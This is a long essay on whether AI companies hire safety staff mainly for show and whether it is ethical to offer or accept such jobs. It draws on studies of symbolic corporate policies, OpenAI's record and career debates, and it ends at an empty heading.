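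Employees hired for show may still believe in their work, so asking how useful they feel is a poor way to test whether their hiring was symbolic. Researchers would learn more by asking when the company last changed a product because of something the employee found.

### Performance reviews and promotion

Safety work can slow a career even when nobody is hostile to it. In Rakova and colleagues' study, people who volunteered for this work often couldn't work out how to describe it in their performance reviews. Companies mostly judged the interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams had to translate their results into clicks, new users or lost customers, which rarely captured what they had done.

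Ali and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "North Star" metrics, the main figures a company wants all its teams to improve. A product manager whose promotion depends on monthly users has little reason to spend two weeks on a fairness test. Early in his career, Dave heard that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethics metric a North Star. But many ethics workers found it hard to say what such a metric should measure. When they recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score would count as a pass, and often no such score existed.

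Prevention is particularly hard to get credit for. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had worked on a team that tried to prove that limiting a platform's reach would cost less than the harm it prevented. He didn't think he had seen evidence strong enough to prove this while he was there.

Suppose a safeguard reduces a product's annual revenue of $10 million by 3%, or $300,000, and prevents a scandal that would cost the company $20 million. If the scandal has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the safeguard saves an average of $200,000 a year and isn't worth its cost. If the chance is 2%, it saves $400,000 and is worth it. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for something that has never happened. The lost revenue, however, will appear in this year's accounts and can be traced to the person who asked for the safeguard. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside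 the company, and preventing that harm may be the main reason for having the safeguard.

Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation of how a model performs. This gives them credit for work that employers used to ignore. But the targets reward writing the document whether or not anybody acts on it, so they can coexist with decoupling.

Safety researchers at the large AI developers may have an easier time because they produce papers, tests and safeguards that a manager can see, but this is a guess. No study seems to have compared how quickly any company promotes its safety staff and its capabilities staff.

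Employees may also worry that dissent will hurt their careers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. One interviewee expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. This is one anonymous person's expectation, and campaigners chose the quotation. But a dull assignment or a promotion that comes a year late would be very hard to trace to a complaint, so the lack of documented cases isn't reassuring.

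### Where people go next

The journalist Jacob Silverman wrote in *The New York Times* that most departing safety researchers join competing AI companies, and he called their resignation letters "de facto cover letters". Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a post on an anonymous site, repeats his argument but objects that most of these people gave up a lot of money to speak publicly. Both may be right, since someone can give up shares in one company and still find a good job at another.

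The careers of eight well-known leavers from Google and OpenAI are more varied than Silverman's claim suggests. Jan Leike and John Schulman moved to Anthropic, Lilian Weng moved to Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Gebru, Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo each set up a nonprofit, and Margaret Mitchell went to Hugging Face. Half of them therefore joined or founded companies that compete to build AI models, but only if the start-ups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence count. These eight are among the most famous people in the field, so they had more choice than most.

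Some safety researchers also move into government. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, left to found a nonprofit and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Such moves bring inside knowledge to public bodies, which otherwise rely largely on what companies tell them.

Less prominent people may leave safety work without leaving their employer. In the eight studies that Deng and colleagues cite on this point, practitioners described colleagues who chose projects with more resources. Retention rates don't reflect these moves, because the person stays at the company. If the most employable people switch first, a team could lose much of its experience even if its headcount stays the same.

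The job market also affects how much employers listen to the people who stay. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* describes a 2020 call in which Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump, "I have a staff problem", because Facebook's employees were angry about one of Trump's posts. Two years later many of those employees had lost their jobs. The article argues that trust-and-safety staff lost influence as the market for technology workers weakened. Safety staff who can't build models may now be in much the same position.

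### The people missing from the studies

Most of this research is about responsible AI practitioners. Deng and colleagues note that most of the 161 studies don't focus on generative AI, and call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular.

Safety staff at those companies may not feel the same way. They often have good salaries, an employer that describes safety as part of its mission, and colleagues who share their worries. But they may think that a mistake could kill people, and confidentiality rules limit whom they can talk to about it. One can't predict the combined effect on morale from interviews about fairness tools.

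A few recent studies include people at frontier AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with academics and staff at these companies. All the company participants reported regular internal discussions about AI systems that improve themselves, and one was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the dangers. This is mildly encouraging about the atmosphere, but the interviews were about automation, not morale, and open discussion can go on for years without changing a launch. Qureshi summarises a podcast about off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies, who acknowledged the risks of AI and kept building it. They may be at peace with their work, or they may be uneasy but see no better option.

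The workplace survey *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) included 67 people from Google DeepMind. They gave slightly fewer unfavourable answers than people at other employers, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). These respondents came from the whole company, not only its safety staff.

The closest thing to the missing survey is an anonymous questionnaire that AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, designed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, how companies assess those concerns and which channels staff could use. AIWI plans to publish a report, which should cover fear of speaking up more than burnout or promotion. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and AIWI has to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders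 could answer. Any employee can respond, so readers will learn about safety staff in particular only if enough of them identify their role.

In 2024, *Minimum Viable Ethics* called for large surveys of AI ethics practitioners and warned that the work "may be exhausting and demoralizing". No published survey seems to have measured burnout, promotion or later careers among safety staff at frontier companies. One obstacle is that the teams are small. If 60 safety staff and 60 capabilities staff at one company answered a questionnaire, and 40% of the first group reported burnout against 30% of the second, the standard error of that ten-point difference would be about nine points, so it could easily be due to chance. A convincing study would have to combine several companies, ask both groups the same questions, and follow people after they leave.

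## Are safety staff hired for show?

What companies do with their safety staff's work is better evidence of whether they hired them for show than how the staff feel about their jobs, which can't settle the question. What happened to similar jobs in fields that researchers have studied for decades is also better evidence.

### The charge and the replies

The strongest version of the charge is that companies have an incentive to hire a safety team and then ignore it. Announcing the team reassures regulators, customers and recruits even if executives disregard its reports, because few of these people can see whether the reports are acted on. Acting on them delays launches and can make products less useful.

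A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual revenue employs 50 safety staff, each costing $1 million a year including computing power. The team costs $50 million, or 0.5% of revenue. Delaying a model that earns $300 million a month by one month would cost six times as much. Even a generous budget for safety staff is therefore weak evidence that the company will accept the much larger cost of delaying a release when they advise it.

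Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that looking serious about safety helps OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market their products. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing AI "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Legum's criticism concerns the company's public statements more than its safety jobs, since an executive could exaggerate the company's caution and still act on an evaluator's report.

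Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has bluntly described safety departments as being for show. In February 2026 former xAI employees told The Verge that many colleagues were unhappy with the company's disregard for safety. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, not that of a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that both companies do have them, and wonders whether Musk was admitting that xAI's earlier safety department was fake.

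Musk may have meant only his rivals, but xAI had also made visible safety appointments. When it launched in 2023, its website listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser (Fortune, 2023). Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

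Musk's alternative, making safety everyone's job, can diffuse accountability. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, warns of this risk when people see a responsibility as shared but nobody has a clearly defined role. An engineer who notices a problem may reasonably assume somebody else is dealing with it.

When former employees accused OpenAI of recklessness in June 2024, a spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", according to Platformer. This defence was so general that a company with a purely symbolic safety team could have said the same. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is a much better answer, because the company gave up a launch after its own researchers found faults in the model.

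Defenders can also argue that research on catastrophic risks is an odd way to win goodwill. A company that only wanted to look kind could fund schools instead of paying people to publish tests of whether its product helps to make biological weapons. This is a good point about the general public, but a weaker one about machine-learning researchers and lawmakers, some of whom worry about those dangers.

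### Plans that companies announced and never used

The charge of symbolic hiring depends on the assumption that outsiders reward an announcement even if the company doesn't act on it. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested a similar assumption about executive pay. In the 1980s, large investors complained that chief executives were not accountable enough to shareholders. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward a chief executive for meeting profit targets over several years.

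Westphal and Zajac followed 408 large American companies from 1982 to 1992. They used the companies' shareholder documents to check whether those that adopted a plan ever granted their chief executive anything under it. Of 197 plans, 102 led to no grants.

Investors rewarded the unused plans just as well as the used ones. Over the two days around the announcement, shares in companies that never used their plan outperformed those of companies with similar risk by an average of 2.13%, compared with 1.85% for companies that did. How a company explained its plan made more difference than whether it used it. The gain from an unused plan was 2.83% when the company said the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, and 1.37% when it didn't. More than a year later, companies with unused plans were still 1.96% ahead.

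Share prices also rose at companies with high ownership by pension funds, banks and other institutions, which had the resources to read the documents. But investors trying to guess how other investors will react may gain little from checking the documents.

The unused plans also seem to have held back other reforms. Large investors wanted companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. In the statistical model, companies that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years had about 56% lower odds of doing so (coefficient −0.825). If safety teams work the same way, hiring for show could reduce the pressure for outside audits or legal limits, as well as waste salaries. Nobody has tested this for AI companies.

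Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. Companies were particularly likely to leave a plan unused if the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to adopt a plan they meant to use, while later ones may have wanted the legitimacy that such plans had come to bring. By analogy, a safety team deserves more suspicion if the company created it once every rival had one than if the company created it when there was little to gain.

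Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, examined 544 share buyback programmes that companies adopted between 1986 and 1990. On average, a company bought only 9% of the shares available under its programme in a given year. Companies bought less if their chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because most directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. They also bought less if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own buyback programmes, or if they had previously left an incentive plan unused. The effect of the chief executive's power was small, with one standard deviation more power associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year.

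These findings give some reason to look at who controls an AI company's board. After OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Sam Altman back in 2023, it was harder to imagine directors insisting that he follow a safety policy he disliked. But unlike a neglected pay plan, a neglected evaluator can complain to colleagues, resign or go to a regulator. Symbolic hiring is therefore riskier for a company than symbolic policy, which is a reason to look at studies of people as well as policies.

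### Diversity, sustainability and privacy posts

The best evidence on whether such posts change anything comes from diversity programmes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private workplaces in the United States. They combined a survey of when each workplace adopted its programmes with the staff figures employers reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. This let them check whether more white women, black women and black men became managers at a workplace after it adopted a programme than before.

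Training managers about bias and evaluating them on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for diversity, through diversity staff, committees or affirmative action plans. After a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds of each of the three groups being in management rose by somewhat more than 10%. Training, mentoring and the other programmes also worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

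Employers chose when to create these posts, so some of the gain may have come from a new chief executive who cared about diversity and would have promoted more women anyway. Even then, the appointments tended to accompany real change, which would be unlikely if they were mostly for show. The study also counts against Musk's argument, because programmes aimed at all staff did worse than making a particular person responsible.

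The evidence on sustainability officers suggests the same thing. In *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a sustainability officer in top management did more of what outside analysts rated as socially responsible and less of what the analysts rated as irresponsible. The effect on irresponsible activity was stronger.

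That difference matters for the charge of symbolism, because an officer hired to improve the company's image could add good deeds to an annual report much more easily than they could prevent pollution cases and lawsuits. As with diversity, companies that were already improving may have been more likely to create the post. The study also covers only officers in top management, so it offers little evidence about safety specialists in lower-ranking jobs.

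Privacy officers are the closest comparison, because they also work with engineers on products whose dangers customers can't easily see. Researchers disagree about them. Bamberger and Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed nine chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. These officers had access to senior executives, helped set strategy and placed privacy specialists inside business units. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this influence partly to the law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforced broad and changing standards, so companies needed an expert to predict its objections. New state laws also forced companies to tell customers when their data had leaked, which made failures public and expensive.

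For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and others who built technology products, and found that the privacy chiefs' ambitious ideas had seldom reached them. Many thought privacy meant security or giving users a notice to read, and lawyers often became involved late. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argues that companies turn privacy work into paperwork that leaves their data collection largely intact, even when the people doing the work care about privacy.

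Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of interviewees. Nine admired leaders are likely to be more influential than the average privacy officer, and they have reason to describe their work favourably. Engineers may not know that a privacy officer cancelled a feature before it reached them. Waldman's approach is still the harder test, because a post that changes products should have some noticeable effect on the work of the people who make them. Responsible AI teams did badly on that test among the few product managers who answered Ali and colleagues.

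In these studies, posts worked best when a named person answered for results and could reach decision-makers early. Outside enforcement gave that person an argument that didn't depend on goodwill. In Kalev and colleagues' study, some programmes were more effective at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, just as breach laws helped the privacy officers. AI safety has been weaker on both counts. For much of 2025, several teams at OpenAI shared the preparedness work, with no single head. Until January 2026, no American law written for AI developers protected staff who reported catastrophic risks.

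### How posts become real or symbolic

Executives who create a post for show don't fully control what its holder does with it, and people hired to keep up an appearance can end up making it real. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders adopted a new budgeting method without meaning to use it. To keep up the appearance, the agency had to hire people who understood the method. These recruits believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest. This evidence comes from only one agency.

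Something similar could happen at an AI company. Imagine that executives hire an evaluator because a parliamentary committee is about to question them. She needs test results for the report they want to show the committee, so an engineer gives her access to the next model. By the third model, she knows its weaknesses better than anyone else, and engineers come to her before they change a safeguard. The company adds her tests to its launch checklist. Then a hospital asks to see her report before it signs a contract. Nobody has decided to give her more power, but ignoring her would now mean breaking a routine, annoying engineers and perhaps losing a customer.

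A company's own promises can help its safety staff. *Minimum Viable Ethics* describes how insiders can narrow the gap between words and practice by carrying out changes that their company has made only symbolically. For example, if a published policy promises a test before every launch, an employee can cite the policy when she insists on the test. California's SB 53 has strengthened this tactic, because a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework is now breaking the law. Company lawyers may therefore take seriously even the commitments that executives approved for appearances.

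Gaining power this way takes time, and many safety staff leave or go through a reorganisation before they have had long enough. Companies can also keep the routine without serving its purpose, for instance by running the same tests on every new model after the models have become too capable for them.

A real post can also become symbolic without any change in the job description. A new chief executive may stop reading the team's reports. A manager who finds the team slow may invite it to meetings a month later than before, so that it can object only after the main decisions have been made. The best people notice and move to other work, which gives managers a reason to rely on the team even less. The team still publishes papers and appears in recruiting material, and if executives keep it mainly for those purposes, its members have become symbolic hires.

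Staff sometimes help make their own roles symbolic. Westphal and Zajac (2001) cite a case study by Edelman and colleagues of an affirmative action officer at a small American college, who issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion. A safety lead could do the same by writing a framework so flexible that no result requires the company to stop. The lead may be trying to stay on good terms with managers in order to win a more important argument later.

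### The five signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's record is long enough to check for the five signs of a symbolic hire over time. In the table, "met" means that the company acted like an employer that intended to use the hire's work.

| Sign | July 2023 to December 2024 | January 2025 to June 2026 | July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over release | Unmet: executives decided | Unmet: executives decided | Unmet for releases, although staff could pause some training and tests |
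| Resources match promises | Unmet: the Superalignment team reportedly didn't get the computing power it needed | Unknown | Unknown: OpenAI paid for costly monitoring but reportedly disbanded its preparedness team |
| Access to information in time | Unknown | Unmet for some testers, who reportedly had only days | Met: staff tested both Astra models before OpenAI decided on their release |
| Response to unwelcome findings | Unknown | Unmet: OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' unease | Met: OpenAI restricted work on Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
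| Fate after dissent | Unmet until May 2024: exit agreements threatened leavers' shares | Unknown: OpenAI and a dismissed safety executive disagree about the reason | Unknown: OpenAI and three dismissed researchers disagree about the reasons |

OpenAI's Superalignment team comes closest to fitting the charge of symbolic hiring, but the company's apparent failure to support the team doesn't mean it was created for show. Executives may have meant their July 2023 promise of computing power but not kept it because, as ChatGPT grew, they needed the machines for customers.

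The most telling row in the table is OpenAI's response to unwelcome findings, which changed over time. The company could have postponed the GPT-4o update with little sacrifice, so it looks suspicious that it ignored the testers, although they had only an impression that something was wrong and the measurements were favourable. In 2026 it sacrificed far more because of test results, but by then it also had to fear a second break-in.

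The evaluators who tested the Astra models in 2026 do not fit the definition of a symbolic hire, because OpenAI used their findings. This holds whatever the executives' motives were, even if they acted only to protect the company. The evaluators' position was still weak, because executives could have overruled them. We don't yet know whether OpenAI would act as readily on a danger that threatened only people outside the company.

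The table covers only events that became public. Evaluators' everyday work consists of small findings, and OpenAI could have handled those better or worse than the famous cases. A different judge might also change some of the marks. For example, someone who believes OpenAI's claim that automation made testing faster would change the "unmet" for access in 2025 to "unknown".

For most other developers, the same table would contain even more unknowns. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI launched the model in July 2025 without a system card, though the company said it had tested the model internally. It published a card the following month. Someone at xAI evidently did some safety work, but outsiders couldn't tell from this whether the results had reached Musk before the launch.

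### Evidence of intention

Outsiders mostly see decisions, and the same decision can follow from different intentions. A reader might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a certain team is for show. She then learns that executives ignored a warning that would have been easy to act on. If she expects this from 80% of companies with symbolic teams and 20% of companies with real but hurried ones, her estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Later she learns that the company gave up an expensive launch because of the team's findings. If she expects that from 10% of companies with symbolic teams and 50% of those with real ones, her estimate falls to about 26%.

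The first event raised her estimate a long way, and the second brought it back to roughly where it began. A reader who had heard about only one of them would be fairly confident and might well be wrong. Companies add to this problem by publicising the findings they acted on, while former employees are more likely to talk about those the company ignored. The percentages are also guesses, and someone who distrusts the company would choose different ones.

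Executives may also have approved the same post for different reasons, which their colleagues may not know. So even an honest insider can often report only that managers ignored the work.

Westphal and Zajac could identify unused pay plans because companies had to disclose both the plans and the grants. AI companies publish their frameworks and system cards, but they don't publish comparable records of what they did with each finding. The most useful record would be a complete log of serious findings, with the date of each, the decision that followed and the reason for it. This would show how often executives acted, including in the many cases too minor to make the news. A similar log of requests for staff and computing power would show how often executives granted them.

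Other internal documents would be better evidence of intention. The memo proposing a post should explain what problem it was meant to solve, and earlier drafts might show that executives removed a power to delay launches. If the company had booked the launch event and told customers the date before testing began, the tests were unlikely to change much. Bonus criteria are also useful evidence, because an executive whose bonus depends entirely on shipping a model by June has a strong reason not to want bad news in May. Messages in which managers discuss how an appointment will look to a regulator would be the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to misread, because managers who take the post seriously also discuss its publicity.

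Embedded assessors might see some of these records, but their agreed scope may cover only models and safeguards, not hiring and pay. Courts can order companies to disclose more. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in California. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before a planned presentation to its leaders on the subject. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, his lawyers can ask for the messages about the presentation and the dismissal. The dates of those messages could show whether xAI decided to dismiss him before anyone had heard of the presentation, which would help the company, or the day after a manager read his slides, which would help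 Kim.

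## Is it wrong to offer such a job, or to take one?

People a company hires for show may have good salaries and pleasant colleagues and never learn that nobody meant to use their results. If the company has wronged anyone, it did so by misleading the recruits or the public.

### The case against the employer

The argument that the company wrongs the recruit has three premises:

1. The recruit relies on the company's assurance that her work will affect its decisions.
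2. The company has reason to think it won't.
3. She would have chosen differently if she had known.

If all three hold, the company has won her agreement by deceiving her about something that decided her choice.

Job adverts often give the assurance described in the first premise. Many applicants will think a promise that the role will "inform" launch decisions means more than it strictly does, and a company that knows this can mislead them with a true sentence. The premise does not hold for people who mainly want the salary or a famous name on their CV.

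The second premise is harder to establish because the people in a company know different things. A recruiter may sincerely describe a job as influential after executives have decided to ignore it. The recruiter has not lied, but the executives are responsible if they know what recruiters tell applicants and let it continue. Executives may also change their minds after hiring someone. They did not deceive her when she joined, but they start to if they stay silent while she turns down other offers. Some people may have joined OpenAI's Superalignment team because OpenAI had promised the team computing power. Even if executives meant to keep that promise when they made it, they should have told the team once they knew they wouldn't.

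The third premise depends on what else the recruit could have done. Suppose a biologist turns down $150,000 a year at a government institute for $400,000 at an AI company because she expects to help stop dangerous launches. If the company misled her about that, it wronged her despite the higher pay, because she would rather have spent those years on work that somebody used. If it had told her the truth and she had taken the job anyway for the money, she would have no complaint.

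The public might still have a complaint even if the recruit agrees to be window dressing, because she can't agree on behalf of the regulators and customers whom the company wants to reassure. If the company is candid with her, it no longer wrongs her, but it still wrongs them, and she knowingly takes part.

How badly the company wrongs the public depends on how much the hiring reassures people. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that AI companies need society's permission to keep operating, and that safety research improves their perceived safety more than their actual safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to the post, doubted that investors or regulators could tell whether a safety team had first-rate people. He added that staff who monitor a model's abilities well might alarm outsiders rather than reassure them. His first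 point is persuasive about any single recruit, but less so about the existence of a team. The investors whom Westphal and Zajac studied rewarded companies for announcing pay plans that the companies never used. An AI company probably misleads people mostly by announcing the team, with each further hire adding little.

### What the employer could say in reply

Most research in universities and industry goes unused, so a low chance of use doesn't make a job symbolic. Suppose a company pays ten people to try ten ways of detecting deception in models, and expects to adopt the best one. Each person's method has about a 10% chance of being used in a product, and the company can honestly tell them so. Good results improve those chances, whereas in a team that exists for show they make no difference. An employer can't use this defence if it can't describe any result that would change a decision.

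Standby work is also worth paying for, provided that executives would act on a warning and the recruit knows she will mostly be waiting. A company might stretch this argument to defend a team that has no influence today but would be ready if a more cautious chief executive took over. An employee can reasonably take the job on that chance, but it is an odd defence for the current executives to offer, because it depends on their being replaced.

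Published results can help other companies, governments and academics even if the employer ignores them, and for some recruits that would be enough. But the biologist gave up a government job to influence launches, and writing papers for other people to use is a different job. This defence also fails if the company can block publication. A company that wants to fund research it may never use could say so in the job advert, and it would probably still get good applicants, given the competition for safety fellowships.

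### The case for refusing

Ellen thinks that technical safety researchers do harm on average by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, even in jobs that aren't shams. Their work improves the company's reputation and can make its products easier to sell, and a finding about a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it. Ellen also thinks that safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who keep making models larger and connecting them to more things. Managers can order researchers to do work they never agreed to do. Spending long hours with people who have the same employer also impairs their judgment.

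Cotton-Barratt pointed out that some of these reasons make the job less useful without making it harmful. If safety research can't keep up, it achieves little, which is a reason to do something else. Only the boosts to capabilities and to reputation could make the job harmful overall. He doubted that they were large enough, because that would imply AI companies should spend less on safety, and he wanted much stronger arguments before believing that. Ellen partly accepted the implication. Ellen thought companies should stop hiring for nearly ceremonial roles and tell the public bluntly that they are scaling up recklessly. Ellen would welcome staff who narrowed what a system is for, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices do, but didn't expect executives to allow it.

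Some people take a safety job planning to raise the alarm if things go badly wrong. A junior employee may not see the evidence, since companies tend to restrict their most sensitive information to senior people. A whistleblower also rarely gets a second chance, because the company can move them away from sensitive work even where the law forbids firing them. And if the danger grows gradually, there may never be a single document that would convince a regulator, so the employee always has a reason to wait.

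### The case for accepting

Derek Shiller, a philosophy researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, answered Ellen that people with other good options should prefer not to take a purely ceremonial role. But he thought that some might reasonably accept one, for four reasons:

- They can see what a leading company is doing and use that experience later.
- Capabilities researchers may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with somebody who is worried.
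- Employees can blow the whistle and leave a written record of their warnings.
- The company's internal politics may change, and it would then have concerned people in place.

*What should you do next?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names some good examples of the first. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, after leaving OpenAI. An adviser naturally picks successes, so these examples don't show how many people left with nothing they could use.

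Ellen considered whistleblowing the decisive question. If employees exposed malpractice, having safety researchers inside might do more good than harm, but in February 2024 Ellen knew of nobody who had done so at an AI company where they worked. Within months, Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and thirteen current and former employees had published *A Right to Warn*. These events only partly support Shiller, because many of the thirteen had already left, and Ellen wanted evidence of specific wrongdoing, such as the copying of personal data, more than warnings about the future.

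In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that claims to take the risks seriously but doesn't, and that employs ten people who do. They have little money or political capital, so they can only make changes that are cheap and don't inconvenience their colleagues. He still thinks ten are much better than none. By his reasoning, an extra person matters most where there are fewest, and much less at Anthropic, which already has many. Commenters doubted that any useful change would leave everyone else's work undisturbed, or that ten typical safety researchers would have the political skill to get one adopted. If both sides are right, a safety researcher may be able to do the most good at a careless company, but only with political skill that most safety researchers lack.

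Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about safety teams in general. In an interview with Wiblin, he said they probably have the most influence on the technical steps actually taken to make AI systems safe. His job gives him inside knowledge of such a team, but also an interest in thinking well of it.

### Replaceability and complicity

If one applicant refuses the job, the company will usually hire another. A LessWrong commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that the replacement would probably be less skilled and less motivated to work on safety, and that the company would get nearly the same good publicity.

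80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls the general argument from replaceability weak, because an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better work than the runner-up, and high pay suggests that companies are short of talent. It also describes a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would otherwise do it. The article criticizes replaceability as an excuse for taking a harmful job, whereas the LessWrong commenter was mainly defending safety work. An applicant who would do safety research unusually well has a reason to accept if the company would use that research, but little reason if the company only wants an impressive name.

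Replaceability also works differently for a group. Suppose a company wants 50 safety researchers and has 200 qualified applicants. If one refuses, the company can still fill every post with someone qualified. If 170 refuse, at least 20 posts stay empty or go to people the company would have turned down, and outsiders start asking why. Ellen hoped for something like this and would rather see less talented people join. But a boycott also keeps out the people who would have objected from inside.

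Complicity is a separate worry, because someone can share responsibility for what an institution does even if it would have done the same without them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, discusses this worry more openly than most in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could cause or contribute to such a disaster.

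Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but his decision to work there doesn't depend on that. An employee tends to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but one person's work can push the other way, and he thinks several safety researchers he knows do good inside institutions that may be harmful. He treats whether it is permissible to take part as a separate question, and answers it mainly by appealing to a strong intuition about those researchers. This is the weakest part of his argument, because anyone weighing an attractive job offer has a motive to find such an intuition convincing.

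He also worried that joining would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, so he published his disagreements with the company. This is a good way to offset the credibility that an employee's reputation gives a company, but it works best for people who already have readers.

Commenters pressed Carlsmith about money, since an employee with shares can lose a lot if the company puts safety first. He decided to accept the shares for now, citing what he could donate, his own freedom and his family, but did not rule out giving them up later. He also saw a problem with expecting all safety staff to refuse shares, because they would then earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

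### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours's answer is that "it's complicated". Its advisers recommend some jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risks, even at a company that makes things worse overall. They would avoid most other jobs there, such as marketing or making models larger, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. They also think it matters whether the applicant can resist social pressure and afford to quit.

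The organisation also runs a job board, and its listings caused an argument. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the forum writer Raemon (2024) argued that OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and its secretive exit agreements showed that nobody should take the company's statements on trust. Raemon accepted that a few people with political skill and a clear plan might do good there, but thought a job board would mostly send people who had neither.

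Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities too, but that a listing was not an endorsement. The board now listed OpenAI jobs only in security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and that the rest of the world benefits if it succeeds. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them lacked political power and their work came second to capabilities work.

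When asked how he would recognise a fake safety team, Barnes said he would reconsider his view of a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or whose stated goal moved away from safety. These tests would catch a team that does product work under a safety label, which was Raemon's main suspicion, but they would miss a symbolic team, which may publish a lot because papers help the company look serious about safety.

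A commenter named Elizabeth questioned the value of the listing, since anyone likely to do good safety work at OpenAI had surely heard of the company. She argued that the job board would mainly influence people who were hesitating, by lending the job its reputation. Her argument is strong for famous employers, though a listing can still direct a reader to one team over another.

Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the board into two lists, one of employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a longer one of jobs that might do good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, liked the idea, but thought the board must also have room for harsh criticism of an employer. His draft warning compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful. Barnes soon reworded the board's notes on these companies, but kept listing the jobs. Two lists seem a good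 idea, because many people skim a job board and won't read a careful note.

The board's choices have since become more important to AI employers. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager reports that about 88% of recent users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI.

That July, the board stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept junior ones partly because they build skills people could later use in AI work, so it may list a job for reasons the employer doesn't share.

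A critic in the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that universities and governments had lost out. In the critic's view, ethically motivated people who might have accepted academic pay had a "green light" to join companies instead, which left fewer independent critics. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that 80,000 Hours' advice is biased.

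### A worked decision

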